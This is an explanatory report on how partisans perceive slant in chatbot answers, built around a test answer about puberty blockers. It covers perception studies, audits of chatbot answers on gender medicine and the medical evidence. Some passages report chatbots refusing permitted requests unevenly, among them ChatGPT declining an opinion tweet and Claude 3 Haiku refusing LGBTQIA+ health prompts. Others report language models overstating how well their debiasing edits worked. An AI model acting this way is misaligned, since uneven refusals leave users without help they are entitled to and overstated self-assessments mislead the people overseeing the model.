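Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall have run the largest study of how people perceive political slant in chatbot answers. In 2025 they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements. Participants compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They said whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and in which direction, according to Grimmer's account in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Participants therefore couldn't judge an answer by the company behind it, which removed one influence that complicates the news experiments.

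Republicans saw more left-leaning slant than Democrats did, but Democrats often saw it too. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

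This pattern matches the relative effect. Under the absolute effect, Democrats would have called the same answers conservative. A developer who assumed the absolute effect would expect the two sides to complain of opposite biases, and perhaps expect the complaints to cancel out. On these questions, the typical Democrat and the typical Republican would have complained of bias in the same direction.

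The ratings can also help show whether an answer itself leans left. In the notation used earlier for the test answer, the Democrats' average rating is *s* − *a* and the Republicans' is *s* + *b*, where *s* is now an answer's true lean to the left and *a* and *b* are the two parties' misreadings. If the Democrats' rating is left of neutral, *s* must be larger than *a*, so the answer leans left even if Democrats misread it. The hostile media effect can explain why Democrats saw less left-leaning slant than Republicans did, but not why Democrats saw any left-leaning slant at all.

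This reasoning fails if Democrats had some other reason to overstate the slant. Some may have expected a slant because they had heard that AI is "woke", even without knowing which company had made the model. "Neutral" here means neutral to Americans, and readers elsewhere might place the midpoint differently. Comparing two answers may also have led people to notice differences they would miss when reading only one.

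The answers also differed in kind from the test answer. Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition and left out victims' families and deterrence. Unsurprisingly, both Democrats and Republicans could tell which side that favoured. The test answer recommends neither access nor restriction, so its readers have less to agree on, and the absolute effect may be more likely. Jia and Liu's results fit this, since the two camps' ratings fell on opposite sides of zero for neutral headlines but on the same side for openly hostile ones.

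The scores are for models from early 2025. On the study's dashboard, OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17 (negative numbers mean a lean towards Democrats), and people saw it as left-leaning on 27 of the 30 topics. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. People saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics, a lean towards Democrats on six and a lean towards Republicans on three.

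Hall and his colleagues repeated the study with major models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in only three of the five models, and Republicans again saw more of it than Democrats did. Democrats may have seen the other two models as neutral or conservative, so an absolute effect remains possible for those two. Participants rated Grok as the most left-leaning, although its owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent critic of "woke" AI. In the Washington Post's test of newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the exception, presenting both political perspectives in 93% of its answers. That test measured what the answers contained, not how readers on opposing sides perceived them.

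Transgender rights was one of the 30 topics. Harrison and Fox Business both list it, but neither gives its score or says whether it was among the 18 questions. It was probably a left-leaning topic for o3, since all but three were, but probably not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers can download the data from the Polarization Research Lab and look up the result for a particular model. But the score for a question on transgender rights would be a poor predictor of how people read a sentence about bone density.

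### Asking the model to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried telling the models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less left-leaning slant in the answers, thought the answers were better and were more willing to use the model. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

Republicans' ratings fell more than Democrats' did. If the instruction had only moved the answers towards the centre, both parties' ratings should have shifted by about the same amount, since *s* appears once in each. The neutral wording therefore seems also to have narrowed the disagreement between the parties. Alternatively, Democrats' ratings may have had less room to fall because Democrats had seen less slant to begin with.

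Neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. A Google model's answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both positions and described the states as divided. That approach suits a question on which people agree on the facts but disagree about values, and it suits only part of a question about puberty blockers. Adding "this is a complex issue that needs careful consideration" to the test answer might make it seem fairer to both camps without telling a parent anything. A model might also create false balance by describing doctors as evenly divided when they are not.

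Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that people may not perceive a factually correct answer as neutral. He and his colleagues planned to test questions with clear factual answers next. Only some questions about the evidence on blockers have such answers. A review's formal grade for that evidence is a matter of record, but whether low-certainty evidence justifies treatment depends partly on values.

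A developer cannot leave judging bias to another model, because Grimmer said that the models could produce more neutral answers when instructed, but could not assess bias in the way the participants did. The full title of *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that edits by language models made people more receptive to news from across the political divide, but that the models overestimated how well the edits had worked.

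### Being told that a chatbot is biased

Participants in the Westwood study did not know which company's model they were judging, but ordinary users do, and may have heard politicians call it biased. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University tested the effect of such claims in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to change the participant's mind without making anything up.

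Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to see one of four things:

- a blank waiting screen;
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased and are best used as "helpful tools";
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party that the participant opposed;
- the same warning with details and a photograph linking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to that party.

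The researchers could use true information about Altman for both versions of the last message. Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's re-election and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen, and by 0.86 among those who saw the warning with details about Altman. That warning made the chatbot 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who gave up the view entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made almost no difference.

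Mentioning Altman's politics may have added little. The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23%, compared with 28% when his politics were included, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Persuasion fell because participants were told that the system was biased against their own party. A developer can therefore probably put a general disclaimer under the test answer without making people less likely to accept it, but a news story saying that the company favours one camp might make them much less likely to.

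The warnings in the experiment came from researchers, not politicians. Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", and some left-wing organisers have started a campaign to quit ChatGPT. People might believe such a claim more readily from a politician they like and dismiss it from one they dislike, but the experiment did not test this. Members of both parties were open to the suggestion. Among people who had seen only a blank screen, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. Among people given either party-specific warning, this difference was not statistically significant.

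The transcripts suggest that the strongest version of the warning led people to challenge the chatbot rather than ignore it. They wrote more and argued more, although the researchers used another language model to judge how argumentative each transcript was. In the Beirut research and other news experiments, viewers' reactions could not change the programme. Here, argumentative participants received different replies from receptive ones, so changes in ChatGPT's replies may explain part of the lost persuasion. A supporter of access who expects a hostile answer about blockers and starts by challenging the chatbot could get a more defensive answer than someone else would.

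Real slant in a chatbot can also influence the decisions of people who don't know about it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found this by having people discuss unfamiliar political topics, or how to divide money among four areas of government, with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot.

### The missing test on gender medicine

No published experiment appears to have asked supporters of access and supporters of restriction to rate the slant of the same chatbot answer on gender medicine. The prediction that they would disagree about the test answer rests on studies of other subjects. *Transphobia Is in the Eye of the Prompter* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2025) examines language models from trans-centred perspectives. This approach can reveal faults that other readers miss, but it cannot measure how much the two sides disagree. A large study of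 how approval varies with people's position on an issue comes closer to such an experiment, but approving of an answer is different from finding it free of slant.

The Westwood study is the closest on perceived slant, but it compares political parties, which are only a rough match for the camps. Some Democrats support restriction and some Republicans support access, so the difference between the parties probably understates the difference between the camps. Suppose that 80% of Democrats support access and 20% support restriction, that the proportions are reversed among Republicans, and that a person's view on the issue alone determines their rating. If the camps are one point apart, the Democrats' average includes 20% of people from the other camp, and so does the Republicans'. The parties will then differ by only 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 points. (The percentages are invented.)

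Party loyalty could also have the opposite effect and make people suspicious of an answer to a medical question on which they have no firm view. Someone who calls the test answer left-leaning may mean that it sounds like a Democrat, not that it favours giving the drugs to 13-year-olds. The American results are an even weaker guide to Britain or New Zealand, where the parties divide differently on this subject.

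## Sorting the complaints about chatbot answers on gender medicine

Without an experiment on gender medicine, a developer has to work from complaints. The first step is to find out whether both sides saw the same answer, since complaints about different answers may both be right.

### Whether both camps saw the same answer

On 14 October 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on X that "irreversible gender-affirming surgeries or puberty blockers" for children were child abuse. According to PinkNews' *Grok claims gender-affirming care for trans youth is ‘child abuse’*, Grok was responding to a user who had replied to a post by Musk. Musk had described doctors who provide such treatment as "modern-day Mengeles", and the user asked Grok, "would you consider this child ab-se?"

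Conservative groups complain about other chatbots. By late May 2026, Fox News had reported claims by the Media Research Center (MRC), a right-leaning media monitor, that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude lean left. In Fox's main example, the three chatbots were asked about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and said little or nothing about his offensive old Reddit posts. Google replied that it had designed Gemini to be neutral. None of the examples was about medicine. An MRC vice president made a partial exception for Grok, which had credited Fox's story.

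The two complaints don't contradict each other. They would fit the hostile media effect only if supporters of restriction had also thought Grok's "child abuse" reply was biased against them, which seems unlikely.

Two complaints about the same chatbot may concern different answers, because a company can change the model behind the name. MRC Free Speech America's *Musk's Grok gives liberal slant to Supreme Court decision* (2025) objected to Grok's answer on United States v. Skrmetti, the case in which the court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers, hormones and surgery for minors. A year later, MRC Free Speech America (2026) compared chatbot answers about Pride and children and singled out Grok for approval. Among other things, Grok had cited the Cass Review, the 2024 review of England's gender services for young people.

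Transgender Map, a website that supports access, describes a similar change. It considers Grok's early answers fair and says that by 2025 xAI had adjusted the chatbot to favour anti-transgender sources. The two groups roughly agree on how Grok changed but disagree about which version was biased. A supporter of restriction who complained in June 2025 and a supporter of access who complained that October could both have been right, since they may have used different versions.

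Even one model in one month can give both camps grounds for complaint if they phrase the question differently. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots separately why prescribing puberty blockers to a trans child is dangerous, why it is not dangerous, and what the benefits and risks are. One was Stanford Medicine's private chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its answer on the dangers raised possible psychological effects but left out any psychological benefit and the position of leading medical societies. Its answer on why blockers are not dangerous claimed that bone density typically recovers after treatment, which the reviewers judged went beyond the research. They thought its answer to the neutral question was balanced.

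Someone who saw only the first of these answers could fairly have called the chatbot biased against access, and someone who saw only the second could have called it biased against restriction. Smaller changes can matter too. Beers (2025), in *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries*, found that Google's AI-written summary gave different percentages and cited different sources for "detransition rate" and "detransition rates". (To detransition is to stop or reverse a transition.)

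One remedy would be for chatbots to adapt less to the person asking. Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of chatbot answers about elections, suggests in Fortune (2025) that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and refine it during the conversation. If developers did this, more of the people who complained would at least have seen the same opening text.

When both complainants have kept the text, the check takes a few minutes. The developer compares the two answers in full, since the same sentence can appear in very different contexts. If the answers differ, it is worth showing each person the other's. Each may find the other's answer fair, in which case they do not disagree about either text. If both still object to the same answer, the developer has opposing complaints about one text to investigate.

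### Two audits and their judges

Two research teams have evaluated large sets of chatbot answers. Both looked for bias against trans or LGBTQIA+ people, so neither study was designed to detect bias in the other direction.

In late 2023, Scheuerman and colleagues put 825 questions about trans people from the question-and-answer site Quora to ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. The researchers used their own judgement as the standard, informed by their knowledge of trans communities. Most questions were hostile to trans people, but most answers were supportive. About 12% of the answers were openly transphobic, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026). More often the team found subtler faults, and members who were not trans sometimes missed faults that their trans colleagues noticed. The trans members also sometimes disagreed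 with one another. Michael Ann DeVito, one of the researchers, says the models had particular trouble describing trans medical issues accurately.

A supporter of restriction might consider the supportive answers in the same results slanted, especially where the question was sceptical. No published audit appears to have asked supporters of restriction to judge a comparable set of answers, so nobody knows how many they would have marked as biased.

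Chang and colleagues applied a medical standard to answers from the May 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, as well as the Stanford system. Of their 38 prompts, 21 mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 17 were matching versions without one. Three medical students compared each answer with what a clinician would recommend, without knowing which model had written it. Using criteria they had worked out with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health, they marked an answer as inappropriate if it was unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or if it breached privacy.

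Depending on the model, the reviewers judged 43–62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47–65% when it did not. The overall rates do not show that the models gave worse answers to LGBTQIA+ patients. The reviewers did find differences in the kind of error. For example, one answer told a gay man with a cold to "be honest" about his symptoms, advice that did not appear when the prompt left out the word "gay". Because they ran each prompt only once, some of these differences may be due to chance.

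The reviewers also began with a view on blockers. Their notes for the prompt about dangers describe the drugs as potentially very helpful when doctors use them appropriately, which a supporter of restriction could dispute. They still criticised the claim about bone density, an error that favoured access. They seem to have missed a simpler mistake in their own neutral question, which called the drugs GnRH antagonists. The usual puberty blockers are GnRH agonists, a different class of drug.

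The percentages from both audits describe models from 2023 and 2024, not the chatbot a parent uses now. The reviewers' comments on individual answers are more useful to a developer, because the reviewers name the fault and anyone can dispute what they wrote.

### Seven kinds of complaint

After matching a complaint to a text, a developer needs to identify the alleged fault. The complaints in this table are invented, and all except those about refusals concern the test answer.

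| Kind | From a supporter of access | From a supporter of restriction | What a record can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Not every review rates the evidence as low certainty." | "'Pause' is wrong. Puberty doesn't just pick up where it left off." | Whether the claim matches the research |
| Omission | "You never mention the distress of an unwanted puberty." | "You never mention how many go on to hormones." | Whether the fact is missing, but not whether it belongs |
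| Choice of sources | "Why rely on reviews that governments ordered?" | "Why rely on associations whose members prescribe the drugs?" | Whether the source exists and supports the sentence |
| Wording | "'Low certainty' will sound like 'doesn't work'." | "'Carefully assessed' assumes that the assessments are careful." | What a term means to doctors, and what readers take it to mean |
| Emphasis | "Two of your five sentences are about doubts and bans." | "The associations come before the evidence." | The order and length, but not what they should be |
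| Refusal | "It wouldn't tell me anything about blockers." | "It wouldn't help me write a post against them." | Whether the chatbot also refuses the matching request |
| Including the other side | "Bans are politics. Leave them out." | "Those associations are activists. Leave them out." | Only the facts behind the objection |

Many complaints contain more than one of these, so the developer has to split them up. Grok's "child abuse" reply, for instance, also said that evidence shows high rates of regret, which is a factual claim the developer can check against studies. Whether minors can consent is partly a legal question, and the answer varies by place. "Child abuse" is a moral judgement unless the writer means a legal category. A supporter of access may object to all three, but no single check will cover them all.

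Complaints about sources are the easiest to resolve in part. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, checked the citations that four chatbots gave for answers to political questions and found only 46% of them valid. It found no sign that 86 of the sources existed, and 15 others contradicted the answers they were meant to support. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that none of the five chatbots in an audit of health answers produced a fully accurate reference list. Neither test covered gender medicine, but anyone can check the citations in an answer about puberty blockers the same way.

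Deciding whether a real source should be cited is harder. Beers tried 20 more searches about detransition rates, and Google produced summaries for 18 of them. Every summary cited at least one source with past or present sponsorship from the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group critical of medical transition for minors. Someone else could repeat that count, but Beers also regards the group as part of a disinformation campaign, which its supporters would reject. The group's sponsorship of a paper does not show that the paper's findings are wrong.

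On the other side, MRC Free Speech America (2025) cites a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, in which five chatbots gave centre-left think tanks an average of 3.4 out of 5 for objectivity and right-leaning ones 1.8. The institute was one of the think tanks they rated. The scores show that the chatbots rated the two groups differently, but not whether the think tanks deserved those ratings.

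Critics of chatbot answers on gender medicine make similar complaints about sources from opposing positions. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, objected that Snapchat's chatbot pointed users to organisations that want minors to have access to puberty blockers, hormones and surgery. Transgender Map objects to the list Grok gave a user who asked for the top experts on trans rights, because it considers all ten people listed promoters of misinformation.

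Omissions are easy to confirm, but every short answer leaves out most of the facts about its subject, so it helps to ask whether the missing fact could change what the reader does next. By that test, leaving the Cass Review out of an answer on puberty blockers would usually matter more than leaving it out of an answer about a Pride parade. The prompt also matters, because someone who asks only about a drug's dangers has invited a one-sided answer. Even so, Chang's reviewers counted misleading omissions against the model.

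Some complaints are about wording, with each camp objecting to the other's terms. The MRC puts "gender-affirming" in quotation marks. Queer Science Lab, a blog that supports access, calls "gender exploratory therapy" a sanitised name for conversion therapy (attempts to change someone's gender identity). It repeats a claim that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had begun to recommend this therapy as a first treatment for gender dysphoria. A developer can avoid part of the problem by describing what the patient would receive, such as blockers or weekly talking therapy, but people may still argue about the therapist's aims.

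Parsons measured emphasis by counting legal and medical terms, but the count does not establish how many such terms an answer should contain. An answer about a drug needs more of them than an answer about why people are transgender.

The best way to check a refusal for bias is to send the opposite request. The Advocate reports that Gays Against Groomers, a group that opposes medical transition for minors, was outraged when ChatGPT declined to write a tweet condemning gender-affirming care for minors. If ChatGPT would have written a tweet condemning bans on that care, it was treating the two sides differently. Whether OpenAI had a good reason for that difference is a question of values.

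Refusals can also affect people seeking care. Claude 3 Haiku declined three of Chang's 21 prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of the other 17. The researchers suspected that models were reacting to particular words, such as "vaginoplasty" and "puberty blockers".

The most difficult complaints object to including the other side at all. Scheuerman and colleagues recommend against "all sides" answers because they think such answers validate transphobia, and DeVito argues that chatbots give a false impression of a debate when the science is "really settled". Queer Science Lab dismisses both the Cass Review and a 2025 review from the US health department as misinformation. The Daily Wire's complaint about Snapchat may be similar, or the outlet may only have wanted organisations from its own side mentioned as well.

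These objections often depend on a factual claim. If the evidence favoured one side as strongly as DeVito believes, presenting the two as equal would be false balance. The rest of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a parent should hear the case for a policy that the complainant thinks harms children. A complainant who wants the passage removed won't be satisfied by rewording.

### What to save with each complaint

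Most chatbot conversations leave no public copy. QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026) warns that trans misinformation can go unchallenged in them because nobody outside will know about it, and the same applies to errors that favour access. A developer or auditor should therefore ask for these things as soon as a complaint arrives:

- the full prompt, including earlier messages and any post or document that the user was asking about;
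- the full answer, with its links and not just a cropped screenshot;
- the exact model version, which the developer may have to look up because the product's name is not enough;
- the date and time;
- the settings, including web search, memory, custom instructions, length limits, language and country.

In the Grok case, the word "this" in the user's question is unclear without Musk's post. A stored preference can matter as much, since it may change an answer without appearing in the prompt. Parents' conversations may contain details of a child's health, so the developer should get permission before keeping them and should remove anything that identifies the family.

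Chang's team published a good example of such records. The dataset, from the Daneshjou Lab, has 152 entries, one for each model's answer to each prompt. Each entry includes the prompt, the answer, and the reviewers' verdict and comments. Campaign groups can keep good records too. For NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump in Lead-Up to His 'AI Action Plan'* (2025), MRC researchers put the same prompts to seven chatbots and reported the dates. They asked about political leaders, but the method would work equally well for questions about puberty blockers.

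If the original text is lost, the developer can send the prompt again in several new conversations, but failing to reproduce the answer proves little. If a disputed sentence appears in one answer out of ten, five attempts would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and the developer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the company has replaced the model since the original answer, more attempts may not help, and the developer should record the complaint as unverified rather than wrong.

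## Checking the answer against the medical evidence

A developer who has the exact text can then check its claims. None of the test answer's five sentences is plainly false, but the one on systematic reviews rates the evidence too highly, and the others leave out facts that a parent would want. The parent asked about blockers for a 13-year-old, while much of the evidence the two camps cite is about hormones, surgery or adults and is only indirectly relevant.

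### Pausing puberty

The opening sentence is correct that blockers pause puberty and that doctors have long used them to treat early puberty. Puberty normally resumes when treatment ends, and doctors have used the drugs since the 1980s for children whose puberty starts years too soon.

A supporter of restriction could object that the reassurance in this history comes from a different use of the drugs. A child with early puberty stops taking the drug at about the age when classmates start to develop. A teenager with gender dysphoria takes it at that age, and usually goes on to hormones. The history does leave out this difference. The long record is good evidence that the drugs suppress puberty and that it can restart, but weak evidence about their effects on a 13-year-old's mood or bones.

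A supporter of access might also dislike "pause", but because it makes the treatment sound like a mere delay. *Use of gonadotropin-releasing hormone agonists in transgender and gender diverse youth*, a 2025 systematic review, lists three purposes of the treatment that the test answer doesn't mention: time to explore one's gender identity, prevention of permanent bodily changes that may cause distress, and a smoother move to hormones for those who want them.

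The answer leaves out the child's stage of puberty, and how much blockers could do for this child depends on it. Blockers do not undo changes that have already happened, and many 13-year-olds, especially girls, are well into puberty. This omission matters most to this parent, but neither side is likely to raise it.

### The medical associations

"Some major medical associations support them" is true but understates the support in the United States. The Endocrine Society, whose members specialise in hormones, supports blockers for selected adolescents. So do the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which writes the most widely used treatment guidelines. *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care*, from Truthout, a news site that favours access, also cites supportive statements by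 the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American Psychiatric Association.

*HHS Issues New Demands to Major Medical Associations and More*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank on the other side of the debate, largely confirms the count. It names only two American bodies that have broken with the rest, the American Society of Plastic Surgeons and the American College of Pediatricians. The second is a small conservative group easily confused with the AAP. A supporter of access who wants the answer to say "most major American associations" therefore has the facts right.

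A supporter of restriction can reasonably ask how independent these endorsements are, since many guidelines draw on those of WPATH and the Endocrine Society, and endorsements of the same document are not separate assessments of the evidence. WPATH also faces a lawsuit filed in June 2026 by four states and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which argue that it misled parents (Pineda, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission sues transgender medical nonprofit over pediatric statements*). WPATH calls the suit retaliatory and without merit.

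Manhattan Institute's *The DOJ Pursues New Actions Targeting Alleged Parental Rights Violations and More* reports that WPATH has since defended its guidelines in court as "opinions" in an area of "medical and scientific uncertainty". Supporters of restriction treat this as an admission, but lawyers also have a reason to call a disputed statement an opinion, because an opinion is harder to prove false.

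The associations' positions also differ by treatment. The plastic surgeons' statement opposes surgery for people under 19 but doesn't settle any questions about blockers. City Journal's *The American Medical Association Digs in Its Heels on Pediatric Gender Transition*, an opinion piece against the AMA's policy, reports that the AMA first told the New York Times that surgery for minors should generally wait until adulthood. The AMA then accused the newspaper of misrepresenting it, and at its 2026 annual meeting adopted a policy that supports access to treatment, including surgery, with no minimum age.

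These positions may change again. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave several associations, including the AMA, the AAP and the Endocrine Society, ten business days to state their current position and any planned revisions. The department's announcement, HHS (2026), called this a "final demand". An answer that cites an association's position should therefore say when the association held it.

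Health authorities in England, Sweden and Finland have become more cautious, but a 2025 guideline by medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland allows puberty blockers in carefully selected cases. The phrase "carefully assessed" in the test answer describes a condition that such guidelines set, though a particular clinic may not meet it.

### What "low certainty" means

Most reviewers grade certainty of evidence with a system called GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. The grade applies to one result, such as the effect of blockers on depression, so a drug can have different grades for different outcomes. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, which follow people who receive treatment in the ordinary way, usually starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the grade for five reasons:

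- risk of bias, for example because there is no comparison group or many patients dropped out;
- inconsistency between studies;
- indirectness, when the studies cover different patients or treatments from the ones in question;
- imprecision, when there are too few patients to rule out chance;
- publication bias, when unwelcome results may have stayed in a drawer.

They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large.

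*Systematic review of PSA reference intervals in the gender diverse population* is a politically uncontroversial example. It examines the normal range of a prostate blood test in trans women and covers four studies with 290 participants. Two reviewers working independently had serious concerns about bias, imprecision and inconsistency, and both graded the evidence as very low. Evidence in small fields of medicine often receives this grade.

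"Low" means the true effect may differ substantially from the measured one, in either direction. Suppose the depression scores of 50 teenagers fall by 3 points during a year on blockers. If they would have improved by 3 points anyway, through therapy or the passing of time, the drug had no effect. If they would have got 3 points worse as their bodies changed, the drug's effect was a 6-point improvement. Researchers can't tell which happened without a comparison group.

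Low certainty therefore means the evidence doesn't establish whether a treatment works. The true effect could be zero, but concluding that there is no benefit would also require good evidence.

*Short-term outcomes of pubertal suppression in a selected cohort*, a 2021 British study, followed 44 patients who started blockers between the ages of 12 and 15 and found no clear change in their psychological functioning. Supporters of restriction read that as failure, while supporters of access reply that stable functioning is a success at an age when distress often grows. Each reading depends on a guess about how the same children would have fared without treatment.

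The invented supporter of access in the opening example was broadly right to complain that doctors give children plenty of drugs on evidence no better than this. In 2022, Howick and colleagues examined more than 1,500 treatments in Cochrane reviews, a respected series of systematic reviews, and found high-quality evidence of benefit for about 6%.

Under GRADE, panels decide what to recommend in a separate step, where they also weigh harms, alternatives and what patients value, so the grade alone does not determine what doctors should do. Panels should rarely make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence, but two of the recognised exceptions match the camps' main arguments. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment with uncertain benefits if the condition is life-threatening, or strongly advise against such a treatment if its harms are much better established. This is one reason one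 side of the public argument focuses so much on suicide and the other on infertility.

### The official reviews and their critics

The test answer's "low certainty" matches the rating given by the Endocrine Society, which backs the treatment. Its 2017 guideline "suggests" blockers, its weaker form of recommendation, and grades the evidence for doing so as low. Later reviews rated the evidence lower. In 2020 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence rated the evidence on mental health as very low certainty. In 2025 Miroshnychenko and colleagues reviewed ten studies and gave the same rating for depression, gender dysphoria and general functioning. The 2025 HHS review, an overview of existing systematic reviews, also rated the evidence on psychological outcomes as very low.

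The sentence should therefore read "low or very low certainty". This correction will please supporters of restriction, but it is based on the reviews, not on the supporters' complaint about order and tone.

The reviews behind the Cass Review used a different scale. Taylor and colleagues at the University of York rated 50 individual studies of puberty blockers in adolescents, one as high quality, 25 as moderate and 24 as low. They found the results on mental health too limited and inconsistent to support a conclusion. A chatbot answer that includes "Cass graded the evidence as low certainty" is mistaken, because these ratings measure the quality of single studies rather than the certainty of a combined result.

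Both camps repeat errors about this work. Some supporters of access claim that the York team threw out 98% of the research. The team rated only two of the 103 studies in its reviews of blockers and hormones as high quality, but it used 60 of the 103 (58%) in its synthesis. Some supporters of restriction claim that Cass showed blockers do not work. The review called this an "area of remarkably weak evidence", according to OUTinPerth's *UK High Court clears the way for puberty blocker trial to proceed*, and recommended a trial. Some of the review's admirers are dismayed by that recommendation. MacLachlan, for example, quotes Cass against blockers in *Responsible Adults Protect Children From Harm*, a post for Genspect, and then attacks her for supporting research on them.

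The published criticism of the Cass Review is more careful. Noone and colleagues (2025) argue that the York team departed from its registered plan, partly by changing the tool for scoring studies, and that the final report used the team's findings to make claims they did not support. Others object that the review held the field to a standard it cannot meet, because patients soon notice whether their puberty has stopped, so no trial can hide who got the drug. They are right about blinding, but it does not account for the York ratings, which were for studies that were not randomised.

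Critics of the HHS review have a stronger case about its origins. According to Manhattan Institute's *Gender Identity Federal Policy Update*, the executive order that commissioned the review also barred the government from funding or promoting these treatments for anyone under 19, so the administration had announced its policy before anyone wrote the review. HHS also withheld the authors' names at first, and the AAP said the review misrepresented medical consensus. Kathleen McDeavitt, a psychiatrist who took part in the review, has defended it in the New England Journal of Medicine. In an excerpt in Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors*, she calls the available studies small, short and inconsistent, and notes that there had been no randomised trials.

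A suspect commission is a reason to check a grade, but the English institute had reached the same grade five years earlier under a different government. Miroshnychenko's review has a similar problem, since the sceptical Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine commissioned it. Gordon Guyatt, a founder of GRADE, co-wrote that review. In August 2025 he and colleagues publicly objected to the use of their reviews to justify bans, though he stood by the grade. Those positions are consistent, but supporters of restriction attributed his statement to pressure from activists.

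Other reviewers of much the same studies sound more hopeful. *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, which covers research from 2021 to 2025 and makes recommendations for South Africa, describes mental-health results as "broadly neutral-to-favourable", while noting the studies' methodological limits. The difference is mostly due to method, because the rapid review describes the direction of the results, whereas a GRADE review rates how much confidence to place in them.

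The effects of blockers and hormones are harder to separate than either side suggests. A second record of the South African review, *Rapid review of gender-affirming healthcare for children and adolescents*, lists 23 primary studies focused on blockers, 28 focused on hormones and 53 that covered both or overlapped. Those 53, about half of the 104 studies, cannot cleanly show what blockers do by themselves. A chatbot that cites one of them as evidence about blockers may be reporting an effect of testosterone.

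### Bone density, fertility and the British trial

The test answer also says that researchers "are still studying" the effects on bone density and fertility. The invented supporter of restriction thought this wording made the effects sound minor, and the complaint has merit for bone density. Bones normally gain density quickly during puberty. Betsi, Goulia and colleagues report in *Puberty suppression in adolescents with gender dysphoria* (2024) that two years on blockers may slow this gain, so patients fall behind others their age.

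It is less clear whether bone density catches up. The South African reviewers write that the loss appears largely reversible once hormones bring on puberty, but Chang's medical reviewers marked down a chatbot for making much the same claim. Both groups could accept the statement "Bone density increases more slowly during treatment and may not fully recover."

The answer leaves out how the risk to fertility arises. Children who take blockers for early puberty generally develop normal fertility after they stop. In gender medicine, the concern is that someone who starts blockers early in puberty and goes straight to hormones may never produce mature eggs or sperm. Claire Coutinho, a Conservative MP, said that the British trial would put children "on a pathway to infertility". Her claim has a basis as a warning about blockers followed by hormones, but it goes too far as a description of blockers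 alone.

PATHWAYS, a trial of puberty blockers, is the most important research under way. Preparations stopped in February 2026 because Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), raised concerns. The MHRA's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial* describes the protocol it later accepted, which has minimum ages, clearer rules for stopping treatment over bone health or cognition, and more information on preserving fertility. The High Court then refused campaigners permission to challenge the trial, so researchers could recruit about 220 children aged 11 to 16. Half will start blockers at once and half after a year, according to Sugg (2026) in *NHS puberty blocker study sets minimum ages for trans young people*.

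That design provides the comparison group that earlier studies lacked, but only for a year. The children will know which group they are in, which could affect how they rate their own mood. The trial also can't measure bone fractures or fertility at 35. Its results could raise the grade of the evidence on short-term mental health but leave the long-term questions largely unresolved.

### Restrictions and specialists in December 2026

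"Several countries have restricted the use of blockers" is still true. A supporter of access could say that it lumps bans together with cautious guidelines, and a supporter of restriction could say that "restricted" is a mild word for a ban. Both want detail, and the answer can give it:

- The UK has banned new prescriptions for gender dysphoria outside research since 2024.
- Sweden and Finland sharply limit blockers without banning them outright.
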